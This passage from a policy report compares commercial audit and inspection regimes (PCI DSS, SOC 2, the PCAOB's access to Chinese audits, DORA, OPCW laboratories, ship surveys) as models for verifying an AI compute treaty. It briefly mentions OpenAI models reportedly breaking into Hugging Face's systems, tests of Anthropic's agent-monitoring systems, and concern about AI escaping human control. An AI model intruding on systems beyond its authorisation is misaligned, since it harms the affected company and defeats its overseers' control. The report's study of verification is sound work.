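An ISO/IEC 27001 certifier has to make its first surveillance visit within 12 months of granting the three-year certificate, and each surveillance visit covers only part of the management system. Payment-card assessors come once a year. Between their visits, an approved scanning firm has to probe the company's internet-facing systems at least every three months, and the company has to scan its internal systems just as often. These scans are automated and mostly find known weaknesses, such as missing updates. The Uptime Institute's engineers return every one to three years if the operator wants to keep an operations award, but they may never re-inspect the finished building itself unless the operator reports a modification.

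Auditors normally arrange these visits weeks or months ahead so that the client can have the right people available. Accountants usually also send a list of the documents they want. Certification bodies can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint or follow up on a suspended certificate, but this is the exception.

Advance notice does less harm in a Type 2 examination than in a simple visit, because the examination covers how controls worked over a period of months. A company can tidy its data hall before the auditors arrive, but it can't easily change its records of what staff did months earlier. A state could rewrite those records, so notice would matter much more under a treaty.

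### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems was an American company that passed card payments from shops to the card networks. In January 2009 it disclosed a breach in which hackers allegedly stole 130 million card numbers, according to Hunton's *Class Action Lawsuit Against Heartland Dismissed*. Nine months earlier, an assessor had found it compliant with PCI DSS, as Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) noted.

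The attackers entered Heartland's corporate network in late 2007 through a web form the company had used for years, according to *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney 2010), an account of a workshop with Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr. A flaw in the form let outsiders send their own commands to the database behind it. The attackers hid in the corporate network for almost six months while they looked for a way into the separate network that handled payments. They then installed software that copied card data in transit. Given those dates, they were probably already in the corporate network when the assessor passed the company in April 2008.

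Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, blamed Heartland at a conference in March 2009, saying it had validated its compliance but had shown a "lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance", according to *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (Dissent, 2009). Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies and announced fines and probation. After a new assessment, Visa put Heartland back on the list in May, less than four months after the disclosure.

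Carr disagreed, pointing out that assessors had passed Heartland several times while the flaw was there. Even the investigators who came in after the breach, knowing there was something to find, needed six weeks to identify the cause.

Visa had also stated that no company had been in full compliance when attackers breached it, according to Dissent. That claim is very hard to disprove, because attackers always use some weakness, and investigators who look hard enough afterwards will usually find a requirement that the company was not meeting. *PCI*, an opinion piece on the security site Attrition, objects that Visa could not have suspended Heartland's compliant status unless Heartland had been compliant. This is a little unfair, since a company can pass and then lapse, but a flaw that was years old in 2008 was not a lapse after the assessment. Either the assessors missed it, or the corporate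 network was outside what they examined. Carr himself advised giving auditors a wide enough scope to catch an attacker who enters through a neighboring network.

Target's chief executive said that the retailer had been certified in September 2013. Thieves took about 40 million card numbers from it between 27 November and 15 December. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that they got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, tested their software on a few cash registers, and had it on most of Target's registers two days later. A 19-day theft can easily fall between two quarterly scans, and even more easily between two yearly assessments. Two banks sued Target and Trustwave, a security firm that they said had assessed Target. Trustwave denied responsibility for Target's security, and the banks soon withdrew the suit.

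Neither breach involved the kind of faked audit that Delve's accusers allege. Vijayan (2015) points out that companies can also fall out of compliance unintentionally, just by adding new servers or software to the network.

A treaty could produce the same argument with much higher stakes. If someone discovered a forbidden training run three months after a clean inspection, the host would say the inspectors had approved the site, the inspectorate would say the host had changed it since, and the rival state might conclude that the inspectors were useless. Inspectors can prevent part of this by recording exactly what they checked, when they checked it, and which conditions must hold for the result to stay valid. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar system for AI companies, called live certification, in which a certificate automatically loses standing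 when one of its conditions changes.

### Short notice or constant monitoring

A short-notice inspection works if the notice is shorter than the time the host needs to hide the violation. At some uranium enrichment plants, IAEA inspectors can get into the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking, because rearranging the pipes to make bomb-grade material and then putting them back would take longer.

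Accelerators are also slow to move. A thousand of them fill 125 servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each. If two people need half an hour to remove a server, a crew of ten would need more than 12 hours to remove them all. Inspectors who give two hours' notice would probably arrive before the crew had finished.

An operator can change workloads much faster than hardware. It can save a checkpoint, stop a training run and start a weather simulation in minutes, before inspectors reach the data hall. Short notice therefore helps inspectors check a limit on hardware but does little to help them check a rule about what the hardware computes.

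The size of the hall also affects how often inspectors would have to visit. The table below uses the earlier example of a treaty that forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and assumes accelerators that do 10¹⁵ operations per second. Real training is slower than this peak speed, so the times shown are minimums.

| Accelerators in one run | Shortest time to reach the limit | Monthly visits that fall during the run |
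|---|---|---|
| 300 | 386 days | 12 or 13 |
| 1,000 | 116 days | 3 or 4 |
| 5,000 | 23 days | 76% chance of one |
| 10,000 | 12 days | 38% chance of one |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 4% chance of one |

A yearly audit on the commercial model would be certain to fall during a training run only if the cluster had about 300 accelerators or fewer. For clusters of more than a few thousand, even monthly visits would be too infrequent, and inspectors would need equipment that stays on site. Ansari reaches a similar view of physical inspection in general, which states could start now but which takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously.

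People who design audits of AI companies have also moved towards continuous assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares periodic, event-triggered, unannounced and continuous assessments, and recommends continuous ones, with periodic reviews only as an interim step. Brundage and colleagues would match the schedule to how fast each thing being audited changes. In a treaty, this might mean checking the power feeds yearly, visiting whenever a large delivery of accelerators arrives, and constantly monitoring the exits and the electricity supply.

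Constant monitoring depends on the host leaving the equipment alone. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras, and the agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production. Turning a camera back on doesn't recover what it missed, so a treaty should require a new full count, at the host's expense, whenever monitoring stops for more than a few hours, even because of an ordinary power failure.

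### What an auditor can conclude

Accountants who issue an opinion, including on SOC 2, have four choices. The examples in the right-hand column assume a host that has declared a hall of 10,000 accelerators.

| Conclusion | When the accountant uses it | What it might look like in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The evidence is sufficient and supports management's claims | The count matches the register |
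| Qualified | The claims hold except for one significant problem or gap in the evidence | Everything matches, but the host kept one small room closed |
| Adverse | Problems are so widespread that the claims as a whole are wrong | Inspectors find 14,000 accelerators |
| Disclaimer of opinion | The accountant could not get enough evidence, and the gap may affect everything | The host kept half the hall closed |

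In a disclaimer, the accountant declines to give an opinion and explains why. Accountants rarely issue disclaimers, and when they do, it is often because the client has withheld evidence. Investors and lenders usually reject accounts that carry a disclaimer and ask for a new audit.

The disclaimer of opinion, which auditors issue when they can't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion, is probably the most useful thing a treaty could borrow from accounting. If inspectors could report only "violation" or "no violation found", a host that barred them from half its data hall would get "no violation found", and its allies would treat that as a clean result. A disclaimer would prevent the host from claiming it had passed, without requiring inspectors to accuse it of anything.

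The IAEA already grades its yearly conclusions this way. For states with both an ordinary safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For states with only the ordinary agreement, it limits the conclusion to declared material. For members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a safeguards agreement in force, it draws no conclusion.

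The rules in the other commercial schemes are less useful here. Under the ISO rule on withheld records, the audit is postponed. Payment-card assessors can mark a requirement as "not tested", which is a good idea, but a company can also count as "compliant but with legal exception" if a law prevents it from meeting a requirement. Under a treaty, a government could create such an exception for itself by passing a law that forbids foreigners to enter the data hall.

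Brundage and colleagues would go further than a disclaimer. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to assume that the missing evidence would have been unfavorable (an adverse inference). They cite two auditing standards as precedent, but under those standards an auditor who lacks evidence normally qualifies the opinion or disclaims one, without presuming that the accounts are wrong. A treaty could begin with a disclaimer, give the host perhaps two weeks to offer another way to settle the question, and only then presume a violation.

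A disclaimer has to have consequences for the host, or a host that is cheating will always prefer one to an adverse report. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) ranks "inadequate access" as the worst of its four ratings, below failure to meet basic industry expectations, so a developer can't improve its rating by hiding a problem. The whole system also gets the lowest rating if the assessor lacks the access to rate one part of one stage. That would be too strict for a treaty, where hosts will nearly always have something to conceal. If a room closed to inspectors could hold only 50 accelerators, a qualified conclusion would be fairer.

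### A long report and a short one

Companies that don't want to publish a SOC 2 report can get a SOC 3 report, which covers the same subject matter and which anyone may read. It contains the accountant's opinion and a brief description of the system but leaves out the tests and their results. The equivalent documents are the short attestation in the payment-card scheme and the certificate in ISO/IEC 27001. In each case the public has to trust that the short document fairly reflects the long one.

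AI evaluators have started to work out rules for reporting findings when a company redacts the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

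These terms are better than those METR had a few weeks earlier for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review altogether, although it redacted nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies have only a narrow right to redact sensitive details and that evaluators keep editorial control, so that a company can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

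A summary is easier to trust when the method behind it is well established. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies has run ahead of the science, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Readers of a summary on that subject have to rely on the evaluator's judgment. Counting accelerators requires much less judgment, so a rival state could believe a one-line result if it knew how the inspectors had counted.

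A treaty would probably need three versions of each inspection report. The public would get one of four conclusions, in words fixed by the treaty. The other governments would get the methods, the number of items checked, the exceptions, and a list of everything the host had closed to inspectors. The detailed evidence could stay in the host country. The drafters should assume that the governments' version will leak, because news agencies regularly quote the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran within hours of their circulation.

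### Reasonable assurance and the four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants give a clean SOC 2 opinion with reasonable assurance, which means they have enough evidence to be highly confident, but not certain, that the opinion is right. No fixed percentage defines reasonable assurance. An accountant may test a sample at 90% or 95% confidence, but that figure applies only to one control. Limited assurance requires less work and usually leads to a negative statement that nothing the accountant saw suggested the claims were wrong.

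Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their AI Assurance Levels indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and they gave the readiness dates in January 2026.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and access | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, some internal documents | At least months; partial access to model internals, staff interviews, computing records | Several years; full access to models, power to examine any decision | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, short-notice inspections |
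| Cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Estimated readiness | Already achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |
| Can detect | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in policy | Negligence, selective use of test results | Most concealment, large undeclared training runs | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden runs |
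| Cannot detect | Any intentional concealment | Long-running concealment, hidden systems | Tampered monitoring equipment or hardware, collusion among several parties | Entirely new evasion techniques |

At Level 2, the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, as accountants do in an ordinary SOC 2 examination. At Level 3, they drop much of that assumption, but Brundage and colleagues expect that a very skeptical reader would still not rely on the audit when the stakes are very high. A rival state is that kind of reader, and a government has the means to carry out the collusion and tampering that a Level 3 audit can miss.

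They describe Level 4 as "treaty-grade" and think it may be needed for verifying cooperation between the United States and China. The auditors would destructively test samples of hardware to look for tampering, check the chips' own reports of what they had run, and pay rewards to whistleblowers who disclosed unrecorded computing. Other specialists would attack the verification system to find its weaknesses. Governments would probably have to take part, to provide legitimacy and access to classified information.

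Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The 8,000 accelerators in an earlier example would rent for about $140 million a year, so a $5 million audit would cost less than 4% of that. A more serious problem is that Level 4 is designed for auditing companies. An engineer who reports a company can usually count on some protection from the courts, but one who reports a government may go to prison, which would make the rewards much less effective. Also, even if the audit teams are independent of each other, they may all depend on the host for visas and electricity.

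### Whether the readiness dates have held

Level 2 seems to have been reached late, and only in part. In the first assessment inside an AI company, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Both visits were far shorter than the months that Level 2 requires. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was a pilot.

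The arrangements improved in the autumn. By 15 October, Anthropic had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, though Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements provide less access than its chief executive had promised. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to Level 2 and may develop some features of Level 3 if it continues.

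Full Level 3 assurance by early 2027 looks unlikely. It requires payment from someone other than the company and computing records with cryptographic proof that nobody has altered them, and a multiyear engagement that began in October is still at an early stage. The late-2027 date for Level 4 always depended on large investments beginning soon. Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years of serious effort for agreements that regulate computing in data centers seems more realistic, since some of the necessary equipment still needs design work. Several of the researchers behind that estimate also worked on the assurance levels, so the gap between the dates partly reflects their own uncertainty.

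### How much verification is enough

Some arms control specialists think AI researchers are asking for too much. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn against planning verification around the worst case. They describe the IAEA's purpose as detecting in time the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, which doesn't require finding every missing gram.

The IAEA's definition of "in time" depends on the material. The agency aims to detect within a month the loss of material that a state could quickly put in a bomb, such as separated plutonium. The goal is three months for spent fuel, which needs reprocessing first, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, applied similar reasoning to the 1987 missile treaty. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early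 enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit.

Demanding more than this can prevent an agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not figures from technical experts. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects AI to make this kind of dispute worse, because each increase in assurance may expose more secrets, while domestic opponents can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance.

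The case for near-certainty depends on how much a country could gain from a single violation. A few extra missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries that each had thousands of warheads. Daley concedes that a large enough lead in AI might be lasting and decisive, in which case a warning after the training run has finished would be nearly useless. The choice of standard seems to depend mainly on this. If a lead lasts only a few months, Nitze's standard is adequate and inspectors can tolerate small violations, but if one secret run could settle the competition, they need something close to Level 4.

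Even then, inspectors don't have to catch the run itself. A secret cluster of 10,000 accelerators could reach the limit in 12 days, but the host would first have to obtain the chips and build a hall with about 13 megawatts of power for the servers alone, which would probably take many months. Missing chips and new power connections would give the other state a much earlier warning than any sign of training. Constant monitoring matters most at large declared halls, where the machines are already in place and a run would involve no such delay.

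The significant quantity for AI would also change over time, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium stays at 8 kilograms. A run that reaches the 10²⁵ limit needs about 320 accelerators for a year. If better training methods halved the computing required every year, then three years later about 40 accelerators could train an equally capable model in the same time. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and inspectors would have to find smaller violations.

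## Audits and private certifiers that already work across borders

Governments already let outsiders carry out checks on their territory or on their behalf, and people in other countries use the results. American inspectors read the files of Chinese accountants, private surveyors certify ships, and accredited laboratories analyze samples for the chemical weapons treaty. These arrangements were not designed for AI, but they are useful precedents because they show why reluctant hosts admitted or refused outsiders and how close the outsiders came to military secrets.

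### American inspectors and Chinese audit files

One precedent involves the United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty would most need. The PCAOB, the US regulator of auditors, inspects accounting firms in the US and abroad that audit companies listed on American exchanges. Its inspectors read an auditor's work papers to judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, but they don't inspect the company itself.

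The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept it out for over a decade. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) limited American access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). In 2010 the PCAOB asked to inspect the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four accounting firms, and Chinese authorities refused. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged those affiliates with failing to produce documents and later settled the charges, according to Clifford Chance's *SEC Releases a Provisional List of Companies* (2022). American law required the firms to hand over papers that Chinese rules stopped them from sending.

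A 2013 memorandum settled one part of the dispute. In 2016 the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm, but the PCAOB could not finish it. According to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between US PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, the Chinese authorities withheld some work papers and redacted others, citing sensitive information or state secrets.

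Congress then attached a penalty to refusal in the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020. Under the Act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting completely. If so, the SEC publishes the names of the companies whose auditors the PCAOB cannot fully inspect. It must ban trading in the shares of any company it names three years in a row, even without evidence that the company or its auditor did anything wrong. According to the SEC's *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* page, Congress cut the three years to two in December 2022.

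The PCAOB's December 2021 determination about China affected 15 accounting firms with more than 160 listed clients, together worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022). The SEC's list soon included Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com. Until then, China's refusal had mostly harmed American investors, but now some of China's best-known companies faced harm too.

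On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three conditions for complete access: the PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations it examines; its staff see complete work papers and keep what they need; and they can question anyone who worked on the audits.

Neither side published the text, reportedly at China's request, and the Congressional Research Service found that their public descriptions of it differed.

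| | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the files | The PCAOB decides independently | The two sides communicate thoroughly to plan inspections |
| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to staff | Chinese authorities take part |
| Moving information | The PCAOB can transfer it freely | Chinese data and privacy laws apply |
| Sensitive data | No redactions; inspectors may view some items without taking copies | Both regulators must agree on how to use and protect it |

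The vagueness probably made it easier for both governments to sign. *Fact Check*, in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, emphasized that the Chinese side would obtain the papers and pass them on. That arrangement gave the CSRC something to show a domestic audience, and it did the PCAOB little harm as long as the papers arrived complete.

### What the inspectors saw

After signing the agreement, the PCAOB tested whether it would get the access it had been promised. Its *Fact Sheet* (December 2022) reports that more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing each condition of the agreement. The PCAOB had already selected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, but told them and the authorities only after the signing. It chose the kinds of audits China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies.

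The PCAOB's inspectors started with five audits and added three more, one of them because a firm disclosed something new on the first day of fieldwork. They also asked for two transfers of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, to check that China would let copies leave the country, and both arrived on time. Four days before the signing, the PCAOB had sent the CSRC a list of witnesses it wanted to question, and it finished taking their testimony on 11 November. A treaty inspectorate could do the same on its first visits and start with whatever the host has been most reluctant to show.

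This is the PCAOB's own account, and the Chinese one differs. The PCAOB reported that the authorities withheld and redacted nothing, but the law firm Orrick (2022) summarized a CSRC statement as saying that China had "tweaked" some personal data in the audit documents. Both may be right if inspectors saw the originals on site and took home altered copies. That would fit the view-only procedure, but outsiders can't tell without the text.

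The PCAOB reported in May 2023 that in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four from PwC Hong Kong, the auditor had failed to gather enough evidence to support its work. These findings show that the inspectors had enough access to uncover failures that could embarrass their hosts. They are not evidence that Chinese auditors are unusually bad, because the PCAOB had already noted that its preliminary findings resembled those of first inspections in other countries. In November 2023 the PCAOB also fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a combined $7 million because staff had shared answers to training tests.

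The access given to PCAOB inspectors almost certainly did not reach military secrets. After the agreement, the CSRC said that audit papers generally contain no state secrets, according to CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022). This is plausible, since an oil company's auditor needs to know its earnings but not where the navy refuels. Davis Polk also expected that the company would help decide whether anything it gave its auditors contained state secrets. Inspectors who can see everything in an audit file can therefore still miss information that was kept out of it.

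China could also withdraw particular companies. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec, China Life and two other large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The Congressional Research Service noted in September that no company managed by the central government was in the PCAOB's first batch. A treaty on data centers couldn't allow such withdrawals, because the facilities a state most wanted to withdraw would be the ones inspectors most needed to see.

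The arrangement has lasted four years, but it is under strain. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and met the head of the CSRC (English summary in China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). He was the first head of the PCAOB to visit the mainland since the agreement took effect, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). He watched an inspection in Shanghai, whereas the 2022 inspectors had to work from Hong Kong, so access seems to have widened in at least one respect.

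An AI treaty could copy the three conditions and the trigger with few changes. The PCAOB only had to determine that it couldn't inspect completely, and the penalty then followed on a fixed schedule. An inspector's disclaimer of opinion should lead to a penalty in the same way. A comparable penalty would be harder to find. Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and the United States needed nothing similar in return. Exporters could stop selling accelerators to a host that blocks inspections, but this would do little to a country that makes enough of its own.

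### Certificates that travel without inspectors

A Chinese cloud company can show its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to a customer in Germany, who will often accept it although no German has visited the company. This works because the national accreditation bodies that approve certifiers also assess each other. Foreign evaluators normally visit China's body, the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS), at least every four years. They read its files and accompany its assessors as they observe a certifier at work. If the evaluators are satisfied, the other participating bodies treat a CNAS accreditation as equivalent to their own. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* calls this principle "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

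Until the end of 2025, the IAF ran the arrangement for certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation ran one for laboratories. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over from both and launched its own recognition arrangement. It is registered in New Zealand, according to Hong Kong's accreditation service (HKAS, 2026). *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026), by the Australian member NATA, explains that the single arrangement will cover everything the two earlier ones did. The merger makes the system simpler, but the new organization still relies on members to evaluate each other.

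GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of ISO's yearly count, reports 96,709 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates covering 179,877 sites. China had 33,359, more than a third, compared with 6,644 in Japan and 4,260 in the United States. The world total was 47,291 a year earlier, but much of the increase probably comes from a change in who reported. Earlier surveys relied on voluntary replies from certification bodies, and ISO noted in its 2020 edition that country figures fluctuated.

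Foreign evaluators can look at only a tiny part of China's certification system. The country had 1,214 certification bodies and about 4.5 million valid certificates of all kinds in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *The statistical data on China's certification, accreditation, inspection, and testing* (2026), while a visiting team might watch a handful of audits. That is reasonable for checking whether CNAS does its job competently. CNAS also has a strong reason to cooperate, because Chinese exporters need certificates that foreigners accept.

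States accept this arrangement easily, mainly because no foreigner has to enter the certified facility, so military secrets are not exposed. For the same reason, it would offer a rival state almost no protection. The host's government could influence the company, the certifier and the accreditation body at once, and the evaluators would see three sets of consistent files. Mutual recognition would be more useful for the tools of inspection, such as the laboratories that calibrate power meters. *Global ACI*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), confirms that the new organization covers laboratories as well as certifiers.

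### European supervisors and foreign cloud companies

Banks in Europe already audit their cloud providers together, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closer to inspection by also letting public financial regulators examine the providers directly. The three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designate technology suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system, and one of the three becomes the "lead overseer" of each supplier. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Equinix, which rents out data-center space, and the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

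Inside the EU, Article 39 lets the overseer enter a provider's premises, inspect the relevant systems, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. The overseer must normally give reasonable notice, unless notice would make the inspection ineffective. A provider that resists can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. For a company with €200 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is about €5.5 million a day, or roughly €1 billion in total. Supervisors may also eventually require banks to stop using the provider.

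Outside the EU, Article 36 applies, and the overseer needs much more cooperation. It can go to a foreign site only if it can't do its job by dealing with the provider's EU subsidiary or inspecting premises inside the Union. Four further conditions must all hold:

- The overseer considers the inspection necessary for its duties.
- The inspection relates directly to technology services for financial firms in the EU.
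- The provider consents.
- The authorities of the foreign country have received official notice and have not objected.

The overseer can enter a foreign site under these conditions, but Article 36 does not let it seal rooms or records there. The provider and its home government can each veto an inspection. Oversight of the first 19 providers began only recently, so the rules for inspections abroad are probably still untested.

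The EU's leverage comes mostly from Article 31, which bars European financial firms from using a critical provider based outside the EU unless it sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months of its designation. The EU can then question and fine the subsidiary, even if it never visits a data center in Virginia. If the overseer can't inspect abroad, it works from the facts and documents it has, and it must explain in its recommendations what it could not check.

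The inspection would not reach a military secret unless something went badly wrong. A data hall that serves only an army has no direct relation to European banks, and the home government could object to the inspection anyway. That veto would defeat the purpose of an AI treaty, but the subsidiary rule could help with companies that want to sell AI services abroad. A country could require any foreign developer that serves its users to keep a local office, with records of which data centers handle those users' requests. Regulators would then learn something about the accelerators that serve users, but nothing about a cluster used only for training.

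### Laboratories for chemical weapons

One arms control treaty already relies on a private standard. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW inspectors can analyze samples on site, but at least two designated laboratories must analyze any sample sent elsewhere. To be designated, a laboratory must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard also used by laboratories that test drinking water and steel. It must also do well in three consecutive OPCW proficiency tests, and then pass one every year.

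In a proficiency test, the OPCW sends laboratories samples containing undisclosed chemicals, which they have a short time to identify. A laboratory fails if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there. Most of the laboratories are run by governments or universities, and several belong to defense ministries, but their accreditation comes from the same national bodies that accredit commercial laboratories. The tests and accreditation address only competence. To guard against national bias, the OPCW uses more than one laboratory, from countries it selects, and mixes blanks and prepared control samples with the real ones without telling the laboratories which is which.

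The method had a public test after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ, which he associated with Western countries. The OPCW replied that the laboratory had found a precursor of BZ that the OPCW itself had put into a control sample. The control sample worked as intended, but a hostile government was able to misuse it. An inspectorate that uses decoys should record their contents in advance, in a sealed file that both sides can open later.

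The OPCW's public summary of the Salisbury case left out the name and structure of the poison, which went to member states in a classified report. This is the closest any of these arrangements has come to a military secret, since Britain said the agent came from a secret Russian program. But the samples came from Salisbury, so no laboratory had to enter a Russian facility.

Host states also accept chemical analysis at their own plants because the instruments can hide most of what they measure. The OPCW's portable equipment can run in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares a sample with an agreed library of treaty-relevant chemicals and displays only the matches. The inspector learns whether a plant's waste contains a nerve-agent precursor without seeing the recipe for the plant's new pesticide. A workload monitor that reported only matches with an agreed list of forbidden training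 patterns would work the same way. Chemicals are easier to match than workloads, because a molecule has a fixed structure that the host can't rewrite to look like a different one.

Laboratories could test accelerators much as they test samples. If inspectors suspected that a chip's security features had been altered, they could send it to two laboratories in different countries, along with several genuine chips and one that the inspectorate had altered itself. If a laboratory missed the known alteration, the inspectors would know not to rely on its clean result for the suspect chip. Laboratories could start practicing on ordinary commercial chips now, before any treaty exists.

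### Private surveyors who certify ships

Governments have delegated ship inspections to private bodies for much longer. A merchant ship needs certificates from the country whose flag it flies, showing that it meets international rules on safety and pollution. Many flag states have few surveyors of their own, so the main safety convention allows them to appoint outside organizations, usually classification societies such as Lloyd's Register, DNV or the China Classification Society. Classification societies began as private bodies that assessed the condition of ships for insurers. Under a code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, the flag state must check that a society is competent, and it remains responsible for the certificates issued in its name.

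The shipowner chooses and pays the classification society, so the arrangement has the same conflict of interest as a commercial audit. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, which the Italian society RINA had certified, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The EU then tightened its rules on the societies it recognizes, and in 2012 France's highest court upheld RINA's criminal conviction.

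Port inspections provide a check that the shipowner doesn't pay for. A country may send its own officers aboard a foreign ship in its harbor. The officers generally have to accept valid certificates unless there are clear grounds to believe the ship doesn't match them, in which case they can look further and detain the ship until the owner repairs it. European and North Atlantic countries share the results under an agreement called the Paris memorandum. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five to six months, and low-risk ones only every two to three years. The risk rating depends on the ship's age, record and flag, and on the performance of the society that certified it. A lenient society's clients therefore lose time in port, which gives owners some reason to avoid it.

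An AI treaty could use this kind of feedback. If data halls approved by one certifier repeatedly failed recounts, inspectors would visit every hall it had certified more often. Port inspections themselves would be harder to copy, because ships have to visit other countries' ports and data centers stay in place. The port state controls the police and the cranes, so a ship that refuses inspection can't unload its cargo. Foreign customs officers could still check data-center parts that cross borders, such as new accelerators arriving from abroad and broken ones returning to the manufacturer, without needing an invitation.

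The main shipping conventions exempt warships, so the rules do not reach military secrets. Navies do hire classification societies to check their vessels, but as ordinary clients who control what happens to the report. The system is also vulnerable to political pressure. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the societies' international association expelled the Russian register, and many tankers that carry sanctioned oil now sail with certificates from little-known bodies. An AI treaty that relied on private certifiers would need a rule for what happens when certifiers take sides or lose their recognition.

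### Why the drug industry resisted biological inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations. The American drug industry's trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), opposed the routine visits, although drug companies are used to inspectors. Officers of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) walk through their plants, read production records and take samples. They also visit factories in India and China that sell to Americans.

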